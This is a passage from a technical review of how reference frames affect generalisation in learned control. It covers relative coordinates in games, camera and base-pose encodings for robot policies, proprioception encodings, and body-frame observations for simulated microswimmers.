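Relative coordinates also raised scores in the ordinary games, where the reference frame never changed. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, the transformer's score rose from 0.54 to 1.10 and the perceptron's from 0.62 to 0.77. A few games account for much of the difference between the two gains. In Asterix the transformer's game score rose from about 10,800 to 213,500, while in Pong it fell from 18 to 13, perhaps because absolute position is useful there.

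An experiment in the same study counts against invariance as the explanation for these gains. Derstroff and colleagues built a simulated game called Tag, in which the player chases a moving target around a square arena with five moving distractors and two fixed landmarks. They trained agents with different objects as the anchor and counted the catches in 500 steps.

| Anchor | Transformer | Multilayer perceptron |
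|---|---|---|
| Player | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Target | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed landmark | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Distractor | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| None (absolute coordinates) | 1.8 | 5.6 |

The invariance proof holds for any anchor in the scene, so an agent anchored to the landmark is exactly as invariant as one anchored to the player. However, it caught the target 1.4 times, compared with 22.4 for the player-anchored agent.

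Because the landmark never moves, positions relative to it are absolute coordinates with a different origin and axes. Suppose the player is at (2,2), facing right, with the target one unit ahead at (3,2). In another episode, the player is at (7,6), again facing right, with the target at (8,6). Relative to the player, the target is at (1,0) both times, and the same move catches it. Relative to a landmark at (2.5,2.5), ignoring the landmark's heading, the target is at (0.5,−0.5) in the first episode and (5.5,3.5) in the second, so the network must learn that both call for the same move.

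No change of frame turns one of these episodes into the other, because the player and target have moved relative to the walls and landmarks. Anchoring to the player helps because it describes the relevant part of the scene in the same way, even when the scenes lie in different orbits. Treating such scenes alike assumes more than invariance to the choice of frame, and the assumption is correct in Tag because the walls and landmarks rarely matter to the chase. When Derstroff and colleagues removed the landmarks at test time, the transformer anchored to the player still made 21.9 catches.

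The player anchor in Tag also rotates the axes to match the player's heading. Since the player acts by throttle and steering, its inputs and actions then share a frame. This may help, but it can't be essential for the transformer, which made 20.7 catches with the target as anchor.

The same study reports another large gain without any change of frame, in simulated table football with the ball as the anchor. The relative transformer beat the absolute one by 49,927 goals to 73. This margin somewhat overstates the benefit, because the absolute transformer played poorly and also lost to a simple perceptron, by 46,105 goals to 3,895.

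All of these results are for agents given the exact position of every object. A robot that estimates positions from a camera would make errors, and an error in locating the anchor would affect every relative position.

### Earlier experiments with agent-centred views

Researchers had already found that agents generalise better when the view follows them. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) modified the picture in several simple video games. Translation kept the player's avatar at the centre. Rotation turned the picture so that the avatar always faced up, and the program rotated each chosen action back to the game's original orientation before executing it. Cropping showed only the avatar's surroundings.

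The agents trained on five levels of a version of Zelda, in which the player finds a key and reaches a door, and were tested on 45 others. Agents with the fixed view won 0.4 per cent of test games, and agents with all three modifications won 22.0 per cent. In Solarfox, where the player collects diamonds, translation alone raised the win rate from 49.0 to 86.1 per cent, but rotation alone lowered it to 1.5 per cent. None of the modifications helped in Boulderdash, where no version of the agent won more than 1 per cent of games.

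These tests used new levels rather than new frames, so they do not directly show how an agent responds to a changed frame. A simplified Zelda without walls tests this more directly. The avatar began at the centre, and the key and door were always on its left in training and on its right in testing, so the test levels were roughly the training levels turned by 180 degrees. Agents with the fixed view won every training game and no test games. Agents with rotation alone won 70.5 per cent of test games, and those with all three modifications won 62.9 per cent.

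If an agent's view had hidden the original orientation, the agent should have done as well on the right as on the left. Before the main experiments, Ye and colleagues found that even with all three modifications, agents had learned to identify the original direction from the avatar's pixels and went left. Replacing the avatar with a plain square improved the results, but replacing every other object as well brought no further improvement, so the remaining gap between left and right is unexplained.

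Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, compared fixed, scrolling and first-person views in an instruction-following task. Their agents learned to pick up ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and then had to put the other seven on the bed without further training. In a grid world seen from above, agents with a fixed view succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Agents whose view scrolled with them succeeded 60 per cent of the time, close to the 63 per cent achieved by agents with a first-person view in a three-dimensional room.

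The scrolling view also hid part of the room, which might have forced the agents to remember more. Hill and colleagues therefore enlarged the view until the whole room was always visible, and the agents succeeded 64 per cent of the time. This ruled out hidden information as the cause, and they credited the agent's constant position in its own view. A suitable frame helped here with new combinations of familiar words and objects, which, as in Tag, is a different problem from a change of frame.

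### Rotated scenes and headings

There is less evidence on rotation. Apart from the small robot-arm study by Li and colleagues, no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the Atari experiment with rotation, by training an ordinary policy in a maze or on a walking task and then rotating its coordinates. Tag includes headings, but Derstroff and colleagues did not report a test with the arena rotated.

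Recent maze experiments tend to change the layout. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) moves the gaps in a maze's two walls between training and testing but leaves the start and goal in their corners. No rotation or reflection turns the training maze into the test maze.

In locomotion, some designers remove the heading before the policy receives it. The standard observation for Ant, a simulated four-legged walker, includes velocity along global axes, so the same gait produces different numbers when the walker faces another way. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) converts this velocity to the walker's own axes. Otherwise, a network meant to recognise physical properties such as mass and damping would sort its data by heading. *Rollbot 2* (2026), on a rolling spherical robot, expresses the policy's observations in axes aligned with the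 commanded direction of travel. For such a policy, a relabelling test that turns the axes about the vertical would check only the code. (The cost of discarding the world's frame is a separate matter.)

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) tested prediction rather than control. It trained two networks to predict the result of pushing a block, using only pushes whose directions lay within one 90-degree wedge. The test rotated a single set of new pushes into each quadrant, so that all four were equally difficult. The ordinary network's relative error was 0.017 in the training quadrant, 0.071 and 0.074 in the neighbouring ones, and 0.269 in the opposite one. The other network had built-in rotation symmetry, which guarantees equal error in every quadrant, and its error was 0.011 in all four. The pushes had to stay away from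 the walls because the walls did not rotate with them. When the block hit a wall, the true outcome differed from the rotated one by up to 11.7 pixels.

*Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained two agents, one ordinary and one with built-in rotation symmetry, to move objects with a simulated robot arm. The goals in training were all in one quadrant of the workspace, while the goals in testing could be anywhere in it. Both agents did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace. The symmetric agent did better than the ordinary one, but the comparison averages only three training runs.

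*Beyond Topology* (2025) tested reflection in a legged robot whose policy had built-in mirror symmetry. The test commands reversed the sideways and turning directions used in training, and in simulation the robot followed them about as well as the training commands. The real robot also turned stably on the spot at one radian per second for 15 seconds in both the trained direction and the new one. The design already guaranteed mirrored actions for mirrored inputs, and the hardware test showed that the robot's body and the floor were symmetric enough for those actions to work.

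## Robot policies under new cameras and new robot bases

Sliding an Atari picture sideways moves every object by the same number of pixels, but moving a robot's camera sideways shifts near objects more than far ones. In a simple camera, a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is a constant of the lens. With f = 500, a cup 0.2 metres to the side and 1 metre ahead appears at 100 pixels. A box 0.4 metres to the side and 2 metres ahead appears at the same place, so the cup hides it. If the camera moves 0.1 metres towards that side, the cup appears at 50 pixels and the box at 75, and the box comes into view.

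Moving the camera can reveal a box that was hidden in the first image and could not have been computed from it. Changing only the axes reveals nothing new, because the new coordinates follow from the old ones by a formula. Moving the camera also changes scale, since an object twice as far away looks half as wide. Many policies receive only the image, with no information about the camera's position.

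### Four frames in one robot

A robot arm that works from images involves several frames. The camera frame has its origin at the lens and the base frame at the foot of the arm, while the gripper frame moves with the hand. The designer also has to choose a frame for the commanded actions, often the base frame.

Suppose a robot arm should move its gripper 10 centimetres to the left in the base frame. A camera looking over the robot's shoulder shows the gripper moving left, while a camera facing the robot shows it moving right. If a_base is the motion in the base frame, the same motion in the camera frame is a_camera = R a_base, where R is the rotation from the base's axes to the camera's. If the policy issues commands in the base frame, the correct command is the same wherever the camera is placed, so the policy should be invariant to the camera's position. The policy therefore has to infer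 R from the image or get it from another source.

If the policy instead issues commands in the camera frame, the correct command rotates with the view, so the policy should be equivariant. *Grounding Actions in Camera Space* (2025) converts the recorded actions to the camera frame for training, then uses the calibrated camera pose at test time to convert the policy's output back. *One View, One Action* (2026) adds a prediction in each camera's frame to the usual one in the base frame, because a policy with several cameras must otherwise learn indirectly how each view relates to base-frame actions. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) ran a real robot while a person carried the camera, so the system had to keep tracking the camera's pose relative to the robot.

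Moving the robot's base has different effects from moving the camera. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) separates the two in a simulated benchmark. Moving the external camera changes its whole image but not the wrist camera's view. Moving the base leaves the table and objects where they were in the external image, but the arm appears in a new place, the wrist view changes, and the robot's reported positions and commands now refer to the moved base. In a matching test on a real robot, the experimenters left the arm in place and moved the table, objects and camera tripod together, 8 centimetres to the left and 6 forward. This is equivalent to moving the base because only the relative positions matter. A base shift therefore changes the layout as well as the frame, and a 5-centimetre shift between arm and object was enough to make the camera-based policies that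 Li and colleagues tested fail.

### How well current policies cope

Most of the recent tests concern vision-language-action policies, large pretrained models that turn images and a written instruction into robot actions. Many of these policies succeed in more than 95 per cent of episodes on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 variants. For the camera variants, they moved the external camera back to as much as twice its original distance, moved it around a sphere centred on the scene, or turned it on the spot by 2 to 10 degrees. For the starting-pose variants, they added random offsets to the arm's initial joint angles. The starting-pose test does not change the reference frame, because the robot's base stayed in place. The numbers the policy receives are still correct, but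 the arm starts in an unfamiliar pose.

The table gives success rates in per cent for some of the policies. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 are two widely used vision-language-action models.

| Policy | Original tasks | Camera moved | Starting pose changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all tasks | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 |
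| The same model after further training on varied scenes | – | 92.8 | 30.3 |

Other changes lowered success rates much less. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 88.7 per cent of episodes under new lighting and 93.3 per cent with new backgrounds.

The second and third rows suggest that OpenVLA-OFT's partial success with a moved camera depends heavily on its wrist camera, which the test did not move. Fei and colleagues also replaced the external image with a black frame, and three policies still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of episodes using the wrist view. A policy could therefore score around 50 per cent on the camera test by ignoring the moved camera. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) removes this confound by masking the wrist camera during training and testing, so its success rates are not comparable with the usual ones.

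The last row shows results after further training on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied cameras, layouts and other conditions. Success rose by 37.2 percentage points with a moved camera but by only 8.6 from a new starting pose. The training varied the same factors as the test, so the result provides little evidence about cameras well outside the training range.

Starting poses have since become much less of a problem, at least for the best systems. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2 per cent success from changed starting poses, 6.5 points above its best competitor. Its training gives extra weight to prediction errors along the directions in which actions have the most effect. With a moved camera, its success rate was only 60.9 per cent, 14.9 points below the best competitor. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 69.7 per cent success with a moved camera and 66.0 per cent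 from changed starting poses. Its policy expresses actions in a local frame that it infers from the observation. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, without extra training, succeeded 65.7 per cent of the time with a moved camera and 60.8 per cent from changed starting poses.

These figures are only roughly comparable, because papers do not all make clear whether they followed the official procedure, which *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes as training only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. An overall score can also hide near-complete failure on one kind of change. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a policy that ranked fourth of fourteen overall but succeeded in only 9.8 per cent of episodes with a moved camera. Success also depends on how far the camera moves. In *AnyCamVLA* (2026), π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded in 92.4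 per cent of episodes after small camera moves and 45.0 per cent after large ones, even though its wrist camera stayed in place.

### Telling the policy where the camera is

The most direct remedy is to give the policy the camera's pose. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, did this pixel by pixel. Each pixel receives light along one straight line, or ray, and they described that ray by six numbers, its Plücker coordinates:

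r = (d, m),  m = p × d,

where d is the ray's direction, p is any point on it, and × is the cross product. The choice of point makes no difference, because (p + λd) × d = p × d for any distance λ along the ray. For a camera 1 metre above the origin, a ray in the direction (1,0,0) has m = (0,1,0). If the camera rises to 2 metres, the parallel ray has m = (0,2,0). The two cameras may record the same colour at that pixel, but the policy now receives different numbers for them. It still doesn't receive the distance to the object, which could lie anywhere along the ray.

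Jiang and colleagues trained three kinds of policy on six simulated tasks, with varied external cameras and no wrist camera. Averaged over the tasks, ray coordinates raised success from 25 to 35 per cent for ACT, a transformer that predicts short sequences of actions. The gains were similar for Diffusion Policy (17 to 28 per cent) and the vision-language-action model SmolVLA (31 to 43 per cent). The benefit varied widely by task. For ACT, it was 27 percentage points for lifting an object and 1 percentage point for rolling a ball. Giving the policy the camera's pose as a single extra input, instead of one ray per pixel, had no observable benefit.

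Their experiments also show how a policy can cope without this information. In one version of each task, the robot always stood at the same place on the table, and the table at the same place on the floor. In the other, both positions varied. ACT without ray coordinates did worse on all six tasks when the positions varied. When the positions are fixed, the appearance of the table and floor indicates where the camera is relative to the robot, and a policy can learn to use this. The cue becomes unreliable once someone moves the robot on its table, even if the camera keeps the same position relative to the robot.

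### Putting every pixel in the robot's frame

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, argue that a policy needs to know where the observed points are relative to the robot, rather than where the camera is. A depth sensor makes this possible. If a pixel at image position ũ has depth D, its position in the base frame is

x = R(D K⁻¹ũ) + t,

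where K describes the lens, and R and t give the camera's orientation and position in the base frame. Whichever camera observes it, the same point on a door handle has the same x, apart from measurement error.

Their policy is a transformer that divides each image into patches. It attaches to every patch the base-frame position of its centre, and does the same for the gripper and for each planned future gripper position. A technique called rotary encoding then makes the attention between two items depend on their relative position. It rotates the vectors q and k that represent the items by angles proportional to their coordinates a and b, separately for each axis, so that their match becomes

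(R_a q)·(R_b k) = q·(R_{b−a} k).

Moving the camera leaves a and b unchanged. Shifting the origin of the base frame changes both but not their difference. Rotating the base frame's axes changes the differences along each axis, so the encoding is not invariant to rotation.

Nakura and colleagues compared this policy with three others that used the same image encoder and action network. One received no camera information, one received ray coordinates, and one received images re-rendered from fixed virtual viewpoints. The cabinet scores are how far the policy opened the door, as a percentage of how far the demonstrator opened it. The scores for the other two tasks are success rates. The cameras varied during both training and testing in every column except the first.

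| Camera information | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, varied cameras | Placing a can | Assembling a square nut | Cabinet, cameras outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 | – |
| Ray coordinates | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| Re-rendered views | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| Positions in the base frame | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 51.4 |

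With varied cameras, the policy given ray coordinates did no better than the policy without camera information, which appears to conflict with the results of Jiang and colleagues. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Nakura and colleagues also gave the policy the robot's own reported position, used a different image encoder, and scored the best version of each policy from training instead of averaging the last ten.

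How the network condenses the image matters about as much as the positions. When Nakura and colleagues replaced the separate patches with a single max-pooled summary, the cabinet score fell from 69.1 to 60.0 with fixed cameras and from 64.4 to 35.1 with varied ones. Pooling helped the game-playing networks of Trumpp and colleagues, but a robot arm must reach for a particular place, and pooling discards much of the information about where that place is.

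Expressing the observations in the base frame still does not make a policy exactly invariant to the camera, because a new view hides different surfaces. A policy that received only a cloud of 3D points in the base frame scored 50.9 on the cabinet with fixed cameras and 43.9 with varied ones, a small drop but from a lower starting score than the image-based policy's. The method also needs depth measurements and calibrated cameras. Performance held up under calibration errors of the size expected in practice, about 1 centimetre and 1 degree, but declined as depth errors grew. On a real arm opening microwave doors, the policy trained in simulation still outperformed the two alternatives that were given camera information, in 30 trials each with three camera arrangements.

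### Training on views that no camera recorded

Another approach changes the policy's training data rather than its inputs. A separate model uses each recorded image to generate the view from a different camera position, predicting anything hidden in the original. The policy then trains on both the recorded and generated images.

Whether generated images help seems to depend on their quality. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint averaged about 65 per cent success over four tasks when tested from that viewpoint, and 7.5 per cent from random ones. Adding images from an earlier method, VISTA, left the result at 7.5 per cent, while adding images from the new method raised it to 40.5 per cent. *AnyCamVLA* instead uses view synthesis at test time to adapt the new camera's view to the one the policy was trained on, so the policy needs no retraining. It reports significant improvements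 for both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. *VistaBot* (2026), which also uses view synthesis, proposes reporting the success rate at new viewpoints divided by the rate at the original one. A ratio near 1 indicates robustness, though a policy that fails almost everywhere can also have a ratio near 1.

Training on views from several cameras can help even when the test camera never moves. *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization* (2026) found that this training raised success in ordinary conditions, and that moderately displaced cameras were more useful than very distant ones. Its analysis attributes the gains to better representations of the objects and the robot, not to invariance alone. Higher success after such training is therefore weak evidence that a policy has become invariant to the camera.

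Changing the images while keeping the actions is correct only if the camera alone has moved. When a mobile robot carries its own camera, moving the base changes the view as well as the direction and distance from the base to the object. *MOMASPLAT* (2026) therefore re-renders the images and recomputes the actions. It compares this approach with VISTA, which leaves the actions unchanged, and with a method that varies the actions but keeps the old images. A policy trained with that last method never learns how the scene looks from other positions.

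*ViewPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires geometry only during training, when the network learns to predict the poses of the gripper and the relevant objects in the camera frame as well as choose actions. Once trained, it needs only ordinary colour images. In simulation, the success rate from unseen external viewpoints rose from 37.4 to 78.4 per cent. On four real-robot tasks, the method averaged 68.1 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for ordinary imitation from a fixed view and 30.6 per cent for the best alternative tested.

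### The robot's report of its own position

Most arms also report their joint angles or gripper pose (proprioception). These readings are precise and unaffected by lighting, but in absolute form they tie the policy to the places where it trained. Tu and colleagues found that several LIBERO policies used them as a shortcut. Hiding the readings from a trained policy sharply reduced its success, but policies retrained from images alone recovered much of the loss, so the images contained most of the necessary information.

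*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) recommends removing the robot's state from the policy's inputs. On real robots, this raised average success from 0 to 85 per cent when the working height changed, and from 6 to 64 per cent after horizontal shifts. These policies commanded movements relative to the gripper and had two wide-angle wrist cameras, which kept everything relevant in view.

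A less drastic option is to keep the state but measure it from where the episode began. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, do this with the gripper's pose. Let T₀ be the pose at the start of the episode and Tₜ the pose at time t, both written as matrices in the base frame. The policy receives

T₀⁻¹Tₜ.

If the same task takes place elsewhere, the change of location cancels out and the policy receives the same numbers as before, as with the relative poses of Li and colleagues. Unlike their method, this version does not require measuring the object's pose.

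The policy's actions need converting as well. It outputs a linear velocity v and an angular velocity ω in the gripper's current frame, while the robot's controller expects them in the base frame. If the gripper's orientation is R and its position p, the conversion is

ω′ = Rω,  v′ = Rv + p × Rω.

If the gripper moves without rotating, only Rv remains. When the gripper is oriented 90 degrees anticlockwise from the base's axes, "forward" for the gripper, (1,0,0), becomes (0,1,0) for the base. The other term appears because v′ describes the motion of a point at the base's origin, imagined as rigidly attached to the gripper.

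Luo and colleagues started each training episode of a circuit-board task from a random gripper position within a 10-by-10-centimetre area. Relative to the gripper, this is the same as moving the socket. After 20 minutes of training, the policy inserted the component in all 100 test trials. The researchers compared their method with imitation learning but not with the same method in absolute coordinates, so we can't tell how much the choice of frame contributed to the perfect score. The relative frame guarantees invariance only if the target is in the same place relative to the gripper's starting pose. Otherwise, the policy has to detect the difference with its cameras.

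Alvarez, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) compared the encodings directly in *When Absolute State Fails*. Their robot stands bottles upright on shop shelves, and its arm travels on two rails, one horizontal and one vertical. They trained three ACT policies on the same 2,500 demonstrations, about 70 hours of data, and changed only how the policy receives and commands the rail positions. Suppose a rail starts an episode at 120 centimetres, is now at 125, and should move to 127. The absolute policy receives 125 and should output 127. The episode-relative policy receives 5 and should output 7. The third policy receives no rail position and should output 2, the distance from the current position to the target. If the same episode started at 160 centimetres instead, only the absolute policy's numbers would change.

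Each policy could earn up to four points per trial, one each for grasping the bottle, turning it upright, setting it on the shelf and releasing it so that it stood. Trials at new positions also used a different cabinet and unfamiliar bottles.

| Rail positions | Mean score, familiar positions | Mean score, new positions | Full success, familiar | Full success, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.75 | 0 | 5% | 0% |
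| Relative to the start of the episode | 3.30 | 2.94 | 50% | 25% |
| No position, actions relative to the present | 2.25 | 2.56 | 20% | 20% |

Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the episode-relative frame is the best compromise. The policy without rail positions lost no performance in new places but tended to drift during the stages that need precision. The absolute policy's score of zero is partly a judgement, because the experimenters stopped that test when the arm began to move dangerously and scored it as a failure.

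The absolute policy's poor result in familiar positions is more surprising, because the frame did not change. The policy likely did poorly because the starting positions varied widely in the demonstrations, leaving few examples near any one of them. The episode-relative encoding merges the examples from all these positions. The horizontal rail hardly moves during a typical episode, so its relative position stays almost exactly zero, and the encoding in effect removes it from the input.

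The difference between the two relative encodings is less certain. Judging from the averages, each policy had about 20 trials in familiar positions and 16 in new ones. If the two policies were equally good, a gap as large as the one in familiar positions, 10 successes against 4, would still occur about one time in ten, and the gap in new positions is about one trial. The images also helped both policies, because all three cameras are mounted on the arm or its carriage and so move with the rails. A camera on the shop's wall would have shown the arm in a different place for each shelf, however the rails were encoded.

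Alvarez and colleagues tested only straight rails and warn that their subtraction may not work for rotating joints. Turning a shoulder joint by 10 degrees moves the gripper in a different direction depending on where the joint starts, so the same difference in angle can correspond to different movements. The matrix form in *SERL* avoids this problem because it compares gripper poses instead of joint angles.

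## Observing the world from the agent's own body

The shelf robot that measured its rail positions relative to those at the start of each episode coped with new places because its readings no longer depended on where it stood. This also meant that its policy could not use those readings to determine the robot's location. The robot did not need that information to stand bottles upright, but it would need it to return to the storeroom.

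Egocentric observation gives the agent less information, because it expresses everything in axes fixed to the agent's body, whereas world-based observation uses axes fixed to the surroundings. The player-anchored agents in Tag and the first-person agents that Hill and colleagues trained both benefited from a body-centred view. The drawbacks are easiest to see in artificial swimmers, because a swimmer in a current often has to know which way the water is flowing.

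### Why a policy without a compass cannot prefer a direction

Rotating the agent and everything around it together leaves observations in body axes unchanged, because the rotation cancels, as already shown for anchor-relative coordinates. If actions are also defined relative to the body, as "turn left" is, and the dynamics are symmetric under rotation, the agent follows its original path, rotated with the world. This also holds for agents with memory, because their whole history of observations is unchanged.

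The axes an agent uses to observe the world have to come from the agent. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) gives each robot in a swarm its own axes and rotates its chosen action back into the shared frame. A stationary robot has no direction of motion to define those axes, so the method uses the world's x-axis instead. The paper's proof of equivariance covers only cases where the robot's own frame is uniquely defined.

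Now suppose the task is "swim upwards", and a quarter turn g maps the surroundings onto themselves. Let D be the agent's average displacement over many episodes with random starting positions and headings. Rotating every episode by a quarter turn gives an equally likely set of episodes, so the average must stay the same. But each displacement has turned by 90 degrees, so the average has turned as well:

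D = gD.

Only the zero vector is unchanged by a quarter turn, so D is zero. Whatever the agent has learned, it cannot move up on average, though it may travel far in each episode.

The task "reach the visible target" does not have this problem. If the target is three metres to the agent's left, it is still three metres to the left after the world turns, so "turn left" is still correct. The average displacement over all episodes is again zero, but that is harmless when the targets lie in every direction.

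Withholding the compass heading therefore does not lower the best achievable reward if the right action, relative to the body, does not depend on the heading. It cannot raise that reward either, since a policy that received the heading could ignore it. Any benefit must come from learning. A policy without the heading has less to learn, and it cannot learn to rely on a direction that happened to stay fixed during training.

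### What can mark "up" for a swimmer

Qiu, Mousavi and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation of micro-swimmers in steady flow*, tested the upward task on a simulated swimmer 0.2 millimetres long. It swam at constant speed through a regular grid of vortices that looks the same after a quarter turn. Earlier swimmers in this flow received their heading as left, right, up or down, and chose among the same four directions. Qiu and colleagues replaced these with local signals and actions. Their swimmer sensed two components of the strain, the rate at which the flow deforms the water around it, and had three actions, which were to swim straight ahead or turn either way. Each signal had three levels, giving nine possible observations.

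They then broke the symmetry in different ways and rewarded the swimmer for gaining height.

| What distinguished up from the other directions | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Failed |
| Signals that referred to fixed axes | Succeeded |
| Actions that referred to fixed axes | Succeeded |
| Gravity turned the swimmer head up | Succeeded |
| Gravity made the swimmer sink | Succeeded |
| Gravity did both | Succeeded |

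In the last three rows, gravity acted on the swimmer's motion, although the swimmer had no gravity sensor and its signals were purely local. The dynamics were no longer symmetric under a quarter turn, so D no longer had to be zero. Something in the world must distinguish the direction, but the agent need not observe it directly.

Sinking is the strangest case, because it pulls the swimmer down when the goal is to climb. But a swimmer that nothing turned head up could tell up from down only because it sank, and training found a strategy that climbed faster than the swimmer sank.

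When gravity both turned the swimmer and made it sink, the best strategy was to steer in whichever direction the strain was already turning it. The swimmer then moved like a more slender body, which tends to drift into rising water, and climbed about twice as fast as an identical swimmer that never steered. Training in a random flow produced the same strategy.

Qiu and colleagues used a basic form of Q-learning, which stores a value for every pair of observation and action. *A critical assessment of reinforcement learning methods for microswimmer navigation* (Mecanna, Loisy and Eloy, 2025) found that this algorithm performs poorly on upward swimming, while a carefully tuned version of a newer algorithm, PPO, matched a near-optimal strategy in turbulence. The successes in the table may therefore understate how well swimmers can do with local signals. A better algorithm would not help the swimmer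 in the first row, because the symmetry argument applies to every policy.

A flow can also indicate an axis but not a direction along it. Sankaewtong, Molina and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to swim efficiently in a nonuniform flow field*, simulated a spherical swimmer in a three-dimensional flow whose layers slide past one another. This sliding spins the sphere about the vorticity axis. To swim in a chosen direction along that axis or across the layers, the swimmer needed its orientation in the laboratory frame and a memory of its last two actions. Swimmers without the orientation did worse.

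Sankaewtong and colleagues then rewarded distance travelled in either direction along the vorticity axis, so the swimmer no longer needed a compass to tell one end of the axis from the other. Its own angular velocity, measured in body axes, was now enough for an efficient policy. The spin reveals the axis but not which end is which, because neighbouring layers spin the sphere in opposite directions.

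A single external direction could replace the swimmer's full orientation in the laboratory frame. In another experiment, the swimmer had six force sensors on its surface and a simple "eye" that measured its alignment with a light. It performed about as well as the swimmers with laboratory-frame information, though it was rewarded for swimming in a particular direction only when the light lay along that direction. Swimming along the flow remained difficult with either kind of observation, so the choice of frame was not the main obstacle to that task. Sankaewtong and colleagues suggest that the swimmer may have needed to remember its earlier positions and orientations.

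Knowing which way is up also does not make up for sensing only the nearby water. Qiu and Gustavsson (2026), in *Guided navigation in turbulence*, gave simulated swimmers the upward direction and compared several hand-designed strategies. Strategies that used local flow outperformed simply swimming up by about 10 per cent of the typical flow speed, and strategies that followed other swimmers' precalculated successful paths outperformed it by about 40 per cent.

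### Crossing a current that is faster than the swimmer

An agent that can see its target doesn't need to know which way is up, but it may still need to know the direction of something else. In *Sensing flow gradients is necessary for learning autonomous underwater navigation*, Jiao, Hang and colleagues (2025) studied a swimmer that must reach a target on the far side of a wake, the trail of vortices behind a cylinder in a current. The swimmer moves at 0.8 times the speed of the current, so in open water it always drifts downstream. To reach most targets, it must enter the wake, weave upstream between the vortices, where the water is slower, and leave at the right moment.

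The swimmer controlled only how fast it turned. It received a large reward for coming within 0.15 cylinder diameters of the target and a small one at each step for getting closer. Every episode began with the swimmer and the target at random points in two circular regions on opposite sides of the wake, with the swimmer facing a random direction.

| Observations | Axes | Successful training runs |
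|---|---|---|
| Target position and heading | World | 0 of 6 |
| Target position, heading and flow velocity | World | 17 of 17 |
| Target position and flow velocity | Body | 0 of 10 |
| Target position, flow velocity and flow gradients | Body | 16 of 16 |

The gradients measure how the flow velocity changes from one side of the body to the other. Gradients along the body also worked. Jiao and colleagues then replaced the full fluid simulation with a simplified model of the vortices, and again the body-frame swimmer learned only when it received gradients.

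World-based observations without the heading failed too. *Learning efficient navigation in vortical flow fields*, an earlier study of this task, succeeded without the heading because its swimmer chose a compass direction to swim in. A command such as "turn left" is relative to the body, so a policy that receives the target's position in world axes needs the heading to work out which way to turn.

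The body-frame swimmer failed for a different reason. The wake pointed the same way in every training episode, so the world-based swimmer's compass heading also measured its direction relative to the current. Switching to body axes removed that measurement. Invariance does not rule out a solution here, because the task is symmetric, and rotating the wake, the target and the swimmer together leaves the correct turn unchanged.

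Two situations show why the swimmer needs it. Speeds are in units of the current's speed, and upstream is the positive x direction. Outside the wake, the flow is (−1,0), and a swimmer facing upstream measures (−1,0) in its body axes because the water comes straight at it. Inside the wake, between two vortices, the water can run sideways at the same speed, (0,−1). A swimmer facing (0,1) there also measures (−1,0), but upstream is now to its right instead of straight ahead.

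The world-based policy receives (−1,0) in the first case and (0,−1) in the second. Jiao and colleagues' recorded trajectories suggest that it learned a simple test on the first number, u. The swimmer can make progress upstream only where u + 0.8 is at least zero, which is true only inside the wake. The sum is −0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. The body-frame swimmer can apply the same test to the flow along its own heading, but when it faces downstream outside the wake, it measures +1 and passes the test while the current carries it away.

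Gradients help resolve the ambiguity because they are close to zero in the uniform current and larger among the vortices. As a check, Jiao and colleagues removed the target, started the swimmer inside the wake and rewarded it for going upstream. The swimmer failed again when it sensed only velocity.

The word "necessary" in the title is still too strong as a general claim. The upward swimmer in a symmetric flow fails regardless of its memory or algorithm, but ten failed runs do not prove that the wake is impossible to cross without gradients. The swimmer in those runs acted only on its latest observation. One that remembered its past turns and flow measurements might work out the direction of the current.

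### The same swimmers in rotated and unfamiliar flows

Jiao and colleagues rotated the wake relative to the world axes and moved the starting and target regions with it, a whole-scene transformation. The world-based policy's success rate fell quickly to nearly zero, while the body-frame policy's did not change, as its design guarantees.

The test on u explains why the first policy is fragile. If the wake turns by an angle α, the open current's x component becomes −cos α. The sum −cos α + 0.8 is positive once α exceeds about 37 degrees, so a policy that relies on this test would treat open water as the wake.

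The other tests changed the situation itself, with mixed results. The next table shows how often each kind of policy reached a fixed target from starting points across the whole flow, with 36 headings at each point.

| Starting point | World-based | Body-frame |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | about 100% | about 100% |
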